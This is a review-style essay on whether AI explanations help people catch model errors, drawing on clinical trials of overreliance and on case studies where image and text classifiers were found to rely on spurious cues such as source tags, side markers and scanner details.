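People check outputs well if they accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. On a task with two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer means giving the other one, so a person's accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a_{\text{right}}$ is the share of its right outputs that the person accepts, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of its wrong outputs that the person accepts.

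A useful explanation makes people accept more of a model's correct predictions (raising $a_{\text{right}}$) or fewer of its wrong ones (lowering $a_{\text{wrong}}$). A merely persuasive explanation raises both rates. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. People's accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though they accept more errors. A study that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish persuasion from better checking, because both raise accuracy if the model is good enough.

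Trust and satisfaction are separate outcomes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. More trust helps when the system is right but does harm when it is wrong.

### A trial with a deliberately biased model

A randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary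 disease was a cause.

The nine vignettes included two without a model, to set the baseline; three with a standard model's predictions; and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see image-based explanations of the predictions, while the other 231 did not see them. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

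| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that may be due to chance. The trial does not prove that explanations were useless, because the interval includes an improvement of 7 points, which would have undone well over half of the harm. But the best estimate leaves four-fifths of the harm in place, and regulators had recently said they wanted explanations so that clinicians could catch such errors.

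The clinicians saw the biased model's predictions one patient at a time, as they would in practice. Three biased predictions may also be too few for anyone to notice a pattern, and in a hospital a doctor might not see another for a month.

### Lay people and primary care doctors

Newer trials have added written explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026 under a new title. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, ten that the classifier had labelled correctly and two that it had labelled incorrectly. Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V,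 a language model that can read images.

The table shows how far accuracy rose or fell, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without the classifier.

| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

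Formats that helped people more when the classifier was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations persuade people to accept the prediction either way. Written explanations gave the best overall results only because the classifier was right five times in six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, they would do worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.

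GPT-4V wrote explanations for a separate classifier's predictions. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that the image met only in part. GPT-4V can produce an argument for a wrong prediction as readily as for a right one. Participants also accepted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

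The same study gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the classifier, and using it raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The classifier's wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist bad advice.

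The data do not fully support that conclusion. People who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. On a task this hard, a doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion but gives a different wrong answer also gets the same score as a doctor who accepts the suggestion.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience matters. More of the students were "deferential", meaning right only when the classifier was right. But this measure, too, doesn't separate deference from the difficulty of the cases. A doctor who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would get two misclassified cases both wrong 78% of the time, and so could look deferential.

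Zewe (2026), in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, they scored 8.1 points lower with written explanations, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The trial therefore doesn't show which format works best for doctors.

### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

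The most favourable result for explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to type in a diagnosis for 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Depending on the group, the advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

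Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, by 7.2 over the bare diagnosis and by 9.7 over the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support only part of that conclusion.

| Advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
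|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but just as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the reasoning therefore did not reduce overreliance, but it did make radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses, mainly those that came with an incorrect explanation.

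The group with step-by-step reasoning also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason, instead of 15. If radiologists follow nine in ten right diagnoses, that extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The group with step-by-step reasoning still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases in which the advice might have made the most difference.

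GPT-4 on its own outscored every group. Radiologists could therefore have improved their results by accepting its advice more often, without checking anything.

### Medical students, and text against heat maps

Explanations have harmed students more and helped them less. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students that compared correct explanations, misleading explanations and no explanations. According to a commentary, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students were pre-clinical and answered 25 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

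With so few students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of a few points. *AI Transparency Paradox* reports such a benefit from a larger experiment, in which Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students according to their performance on 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. At those rates, explaining a model that is right 80% of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points but make the model's errors more harmful.

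Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared text explanations with heat maps directly. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The same classifier made all the predictions, though participants believed they were using four different models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

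Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Participants nevertheless rated the text highest on all five qualities that the survey asked about, and they judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text. Choosing the format that users rated highest would therefore have meant choosing the one that led to the most overreliance.

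### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains some of the variation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. This fits the results for the lay people, the students and the radiologists.

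It fits the JAMA trial less well. Those clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, and the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, also reports that wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI. Skill at the particular task seems to protect people. The radiologists, whose job is reading scans, rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, whether they saw a diagnosis alone or step-by-step reasoning.

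Format also affects overreliance. Among radiologists, a list of five alternative diseases produced by far the most overreliance, although such a list might be expected to prompt them to reconsider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five diseases seem to cover every possibility, so radiologists stop looking for others.

The evidence that people defer more when they see advice first is weaker than some accounts suggest. Xu and colleagues showed half of their participants the classifier's advice before they made their own judgement. Among doctors with written explanations, this raised the share of deferential participants by 19 points, an effect Columbia DBMI presents as the weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. But the 153 doctors were divided among four formats and two orders, so 19 points is about four people, and final accuracy was practically the same in either order.

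Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which advice helped doctors more when it came before they had formed a view. The two findings could both be true if people make more use of early advice, which helps them when it is right and harms them when it is wrong.

The order in which a study tests its conditions can also distort its results. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists, first with a system's predictions and then with its explanations as well. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. But they saw the same images in both rounds, and the repetition alone may have helped. The explanations were also not post hoc, because the developers had trained the system to recognise the features that dermatologists use.

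The last difference is whether people can check the explanation against the image. Text about a shadow at the base of the left lung is easier to check when a heat map shows which shadow the classifier used. This may be why adding a heat map reduced the overreliance that text caused. People's expertise also affects what they can check. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided but does not know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, whereas a radiologist can check most steps of a written argument against the scan.

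Fok and Weld hold that explanations rarely help unless they allow this kind of check. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help by prompting people to make better use of what they already know. For example, a warning that a model is often unreliable may lead a doctor to examine the patient more carefully, even though it does not verify any single output.

### The information in an explanation and the benefit to people

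To settle such questions, Guo and colleagues separate the information available for a decision from the benefit that people draw from an explanation. They define three quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{theory}} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{behav}} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

Each $R$ is the average score of an ideal decision-maker given particular information. $R_\varnothing$ is the score from knowing only how common each answer is, $R_X$ from seeing the whole case, and $R_A$ from seeing only what people decide without an explanation. Each $B$ is the average score of real people, with or without the explanation.

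Suppose people are trying to spot fake hotel reviews, and half of the reviews are fake. Guessing would score 50%. An ideal reader of the text might score 90%, and an ideal decision-maker who saw only people's unaided verdicts might score 60%. The information in the text could then add 40 points to the score from guessing, 30 of which are missing from people's unaided verdicts. If an explanation raises real people's accuracy from 55% to 62%, its behavioural value is 7 points. If people already used nearly all the information in the text, no explanation could help them much, and a researcher could discover this before running the trial.

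Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps made with LIME contained much information about the answer and raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heat maps that highlighted words at random also raised it, by 7 points (3 to 10).

Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons. They may have made people read more closely, or made the computer's help look more convincing. Most of the benefit from the real heat maps may therefore have come from something other than their content. In a trial that compared the heat maps only with no explanation, all 10 points would have appeared to come from their content.

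The second experiment, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, had the opposite result. For one set of book reviews, explanations of the model's top answer contained about half the information an ideal decision-maker could use. But people could already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and their accuracy rose by only 1 point. On the beer reviews, most kinds of explanation slightly lowered accuracy.

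Explanations that give no new information can also satisfy people. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing their state pension. During practice, everyone saw the right answers. A third also saw explanations that taught them something about the calculation, and another third saw explanations with no new information.

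In a later test without help, people who had seen the real explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen the empty ones. Those who had seen empty explanations did no better than those who had seen none, yet they were as satisfied with their explanations as the people who had seen real ones. This experiment tested what people learned rather than whether they accept single outputs, but Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations made people agree with a classifier more often than no explanation did.

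The best available meta-analysis is consistent with these findings. According to Guo and colleagues, it pooled 370 results on decisions that people made with AI assistance, about half of them with explanations, and found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average can conceal large effects in opposite directions. In the chest X-ray study, for example, the overall difference was negligible because gains when the advice was right offset losses when it was wrong.

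### Good reasons and correct outputs

Someone who judged explanations perfectly would still misjudge some predictions, because the quality of an explanation does not always match the correctness of the prediction. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Explanations that combined text with a heat map improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. When explanation quality did not match the correctness of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. People were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a good text-only explanation than when it came with no explanation.

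There is little evidence on how often such mismatches occur. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong advice usually came with worse explanations, but they selected cases to cover the whole range of quality, so their study can't be used to estimate the natural rate. In the question-answering results from 2022, judging an answer by its explanation gave the correct verdict 80% of the time, which implies a mismatch in one answer out of five.

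It is possible to work out what such a rate would mean. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its reasons are distributed as follows:

| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong output | 8 | 12 |

A good reason is evidence here that an output is right, since 68 of the 76 outputs with a good reason are right (89%), compared with 12 of the 24 with a bad reason (50%). On a two-answer task, a person who accepts every output with a good reason and reverses every output with a bad one gets 68 + 12 = 80 cases right. The model alone also gets 80 right, because the person corrects 12 errors but overturns 12 right answers.

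On a two-answer task, the person's error rate under this rule equals the rate of mismatches. Judging outputs by their reasons therefore improves on accepting every output only if mismatches are rarer than the model's errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, mismatches must occur in fewer than 5 of 100 cases. The requirement is looser if a bad reason leads to another test instead of the opposite diagnosis, because rejecting a right output then results in an unnecessary test rather than a wrong diagnosis.

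Some developers, in trying to make explanations more acceptable, weaken the link between the stated reasons and the model's outputs. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind them. The explanations come from a variant of SHAP, which the researchers constrained so that the listed factors would agree with medical guidelines. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system, senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, and both groups became more confident. But if the model bases a dose on something medically absurd, an explanation that has to agree with the guidelines may hide the factor that would have alerted the doctor.

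People may not use an explanation to judge a prediction even when they could. In the radiology trial, every wrong diagnosis shown with step-by-step reasoning also had an incorrect explanation, so radiologists who rejected every diagnosis with an incorrect explanation would have avoided all of GPT-4's errors. The radiologists followed 30.4% of those wrong diagnoses. They also followed 94.0% of the right diagnoses that had incorrect explanations, slightly more than the 90.8% they followed when the explanation was correct. Apparently they judged the diagnosis itself, much as they would have without an explanation.

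## Cases of real models found to rely on the wrong cues

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know in advance what a good explanation should show. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so an odd-looking explanation is only a reason for suspicion, and someone has to test whether the model depends on the suspected cue. Published cases differ in how the suspicion arose, and in several of them post hoc explanations played little or no part.

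### A source tag on horse photographs

Explanations contributed most in a case involving PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a deep neural network and an older kind of model that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both had been trained on this dataset and had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse", so the scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

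The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For the same photograph, the neural network's map marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher-vector model's map marked the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category.

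Editing the images confirmed the flaw. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's output for "horse" but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's label from "car" to "horse". The heat map was essential because nobody had noticed the tags before, so nobody had a reason to test them.

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and a reviewer may never open the right one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole category:

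1. Compute a heat map for every image in the category.
2. Link maps that resemble each other, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps fell into $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero, so a large gap after the first few suggests how many strategies the model uses.
3. Sort the maps into groups and have a person look at examples from each.

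The analysis found that the Fisher-vector model relied on one of four cues to classify a picture as "horse": a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in a portrait-format picture, or a tag in a landscape-format picture.

The analysis also exposed a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

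SpRAy groups similar explanations, which makes a reviewer less likely to miss a problem by reading only a few of them, but a person still has to recognise that one of the groups is odd.

Models trained without labels can have the same problem. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, adapted explanation methods to such models and found that popular image models relied on the wrong cues. In medical and industrial inspection, classifiers built on these models lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways.

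### COVID-19 models that failed at other hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would then predict the label perfectly. They trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from a single US hospital.

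These networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance in an external test on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If that means half the margin over random guessing, an AUC near 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the first collection, although all their training images came from one region.

Performance can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than reliance on the wrong cues, so DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. They found the same drop with simpler models, and also when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

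Heat maps then suggested specific cues. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed the letters and the image borders.

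To check two of these cues, the researchers edited X-rays and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random edits of the same size.

| Edit | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give a positive X-ray the side marker from a negative one | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Give a negative X-ray the side marker from a positive one | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
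| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that a side marker can have a very large effect but not how often it changes a diagnosis.

The external test was enough to reject the models, and the explanations helped show why they had failed. DeGrave and colleagues want to go further and require explanations for clinical use, because a wrong cue may also work at the hospital used for the external test. Sex could be such a cue if COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, since networks can recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they were not trained on.

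The evidence that such cues carry over is a good reason not to rely on external tests alone, but it is weaker support for heat maps, because it came from training separate networks to predict the cues. When a heat map marks the chest, a reviewer can't tell whether the model is using signs of disease there or signs of the patient's sex.

Later work found other possible cues in COVID-19 X-rays. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts. Both affect the whole image, as scanner strength did in the breast MRI data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), heat maps highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers call this only a possible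 sign that the models rely on these features. They are right to be cautious, because gradient maps tend to highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the model depends on them.

Heat maps have also been of little use for spotting individual errors after a model moves to a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the model's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011.

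### Hospitals, scanners and hip fractures

A model can also learn which hospital or scanner an image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) tested a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each system separately, and 0.815 at a third. Ranking the patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861, so much of the network's apparent skill could have come from telling the two systems apart. Scoring the network on each system separately reveals this problem without a post hoc explanation.

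*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same problem within one health system in New York. Its models, trained on 17,587 hip X-rays, could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the image alone (AUC 1.00). They could also tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they could detect a fracture (0.78). Details such as the scanner and the order's priority predicted fractures better than the image did (0.89).

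This showed that the fracture model could have used such details, but not that it did. To find out, the researchers kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose fracture-free images that resembled them in more and more respects. If $z$ stands for the matched details, the aim is to make

$$\Pr(\text{fracture} \mid z)$$

the same for every value of $z$. A model that detects the fracture itself should keep its score, while a model that guesses from $z$ should fall to chance.

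| Details on which the fracture-free images matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient details, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient details and hospital details, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The researchers would have missed the problem if they had matched only on age and sex. They found it using only test data, without a heat map.

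But this model was unusually likely to have this flaw, because it based its predictions on ten summary numbers from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues also tested a stronger network from another research group, which used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. Matched test sets can therefore also provide evidence that a model is sound, although the researchers had fewer details to match on in this case.

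### Race in medical images

Explanations did not identify the cue that lets networks recognise a patient's race from medical images. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues investigated because imaging models had performed unequally for different racial groups, even though radiologists cannot readily tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Reading Race* (2021), which a journal published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, they trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was 0.95 to 0.99 on held-out data and 0.96 to 0.98 in external tests.

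The researchers then tested possible cues. The figures below are AUCs for predicting race from each cue alone, or the highest AUC where a cue had several.

| Possible cue | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diseases present | 0.61 |

None came close to the networks' performance. With information about bone density removed from chest X-rays, the networks still reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. The researchers also filtered and cropped images, covered parts of them, and made heat maps for seven datasets. They concluded that the cue was present in all regions of the image and at all levels of detail. Heat maps show where a cue is, so they are little help when it is spread across the whole image.

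They also took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.86, so the features contained information about race. This does not prove that the network used that information to diagnose disease. A developer can look for harm by comparing error rates between racial groups, which requires records of patients' race but no explanation of the model. Banerjee and colleagues noted in 2021 that public documents for imaging systems cleared by the US regulator did not report results by racial group.

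### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The most famous case in medicine comes from a US project in the mid-1990s and did not involve a post hoc explanation. Researchers studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

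Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace the decision to a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have deprived these patients of the care that lowered their death rate.

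The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same rule, but nobody had shown it. They were more worried about similar patterns they had not found, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an inherently interpretable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, each with 46 features. Its form is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

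where $y$ is the outcome, $g$ converts a probability to the scale on which the terms add up, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model included only ten pairs, so a doctor could inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees.

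The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

These graphs are the model itself, so they are certainly faithful to it. People recognized that the pattern was dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. An external test might well have missed the danger, because data from a new hospital would have shown the same pattern if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

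Developers could have checked the neural networks for this flaw too, although the case is often used to argue against opaque models. They could have changed "asthma" from "no" to "yes" in each record and seen whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this test for all 46 features is practical, unlike doing the same for every pixel of an X-ray.

### From a suggested cue to a confirmed flaw

In both the horse and COVID-19 cases, researchers used an explanation to identify a possible cue, then an intervention to test whether the model depended on it. Finally, they measured how much performance dropped on external data or on a test set in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

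An intervention test cannot replace that last step, because even a rare cue can control a model's output when it is present. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so removing every tag could make the Fisher-vector model miss at most another fifth of the horses. The hip-fracture model, by contrast, did no better than guessing when the researchers matched the images.

An external test does not show why a model failed. Performance may fall because the new hospital has different patients, different labels or worse images. A developer who knows which cue the model relies on can remove it or collect better data, and intervention tests help confirm that the developer has found the right cue.

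The first step, thinking of a cue to test, doesn't have to involve an explanation. In the hip-fracture case, the idea came from hospital records, and in the asthma case it came from a different model. Thinking of the right cue is the important step, since testing it is usually easier.

### UNMASK: an automated search for shortcuts in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the procedure for text classifiers. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The system works as follows:

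1. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the second sentence. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates.
2. The system removes duplicates and has another language model check whether the code matches its description. Faulty code goes back for rewriting. This left 172 patterns.
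3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, provided that the association also holds in a separate part of the data. The system then selects the top ten.
4. The system finds examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually indicates. If the classifier wrongly gives the usual label more often for these than for examples without the pattern, the pattern advances. All ten did.
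5. GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
6. The classifier runs on both versions. UNMASK confirms the pattern if removing it makes the associated label less probable by more than a set threshold and the change is statistically significant.
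7. Developers can use the same code to sort the training data by pattern and label, then retrain the classifier so that it relies less on the pattern.

In step 6, the effect for an original text $x$ and its rewritten version $x'$ is

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x)$$

where $y_k$ is the label that the pattern indicates. If a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 for a pair containing "never" and 0.72 for the version without it, the effect is −8 percentage points.

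UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a language model from 2018, and six for RoBERTa, from 2019. The strongest pattern was word overlap. Rewriting sentence pairs to share fewer words lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points. On HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap, the best of several retraining methods raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

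The pattern with the strongest statistical association, words such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, failed the intervention test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, which is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern had an average effect of 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach statistical significance.

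UNMASK also found ten patterns in a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and confirmed all of them for both models. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Removing these lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, although the rewriting often removed several patterns at once, which inflates the measured effect of each. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method that needed people to label the groups had reached 70.1%.

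The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot". Most people would consider an insult a better reason than the word "Muslim" to call a comment toxic, but UNMASK confirms both in the same way.

For film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns of words such as "bad" and "excellent" and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as a success, because such words are part of what the task measures. But the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores them. A review rewritten without "bad" but still negative has to use other negative wording, which may be enough to keep the output the same.

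UNMASK draws its suggestions from the training data, so it needs no post hoc explanation of the classifier. However, a reviewer must have access to that data, and UNMASK can find only cues that a line of code can detect. In the fake-news corpus, a line of code could detect the news agency's name but not its house style. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had documented their shortcuts. The results therefore show that UNMASK can rediscover known flaws in small, old models, but not whether it can find unknown flaws in new ones.

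### Missed flaws and the missing detection rate

Case reports cannot show how often explanations reveal a flaw. The detection rate is

$$\frac{\text{flaws found}}{\text{flaws found} + \text{flaws missed}}$$

and published cases supply only the flaws found. If a reviewer reads some heat maps, sees nothing wrong and releases a flawed model, there is usually nothing to publish. Ten successful cases could come from 12 flawed models or from 1,000. False alarms are also likely to go unreported, since a developer who tests a suspicious cue and finds that it has no effect will probably just carry on.

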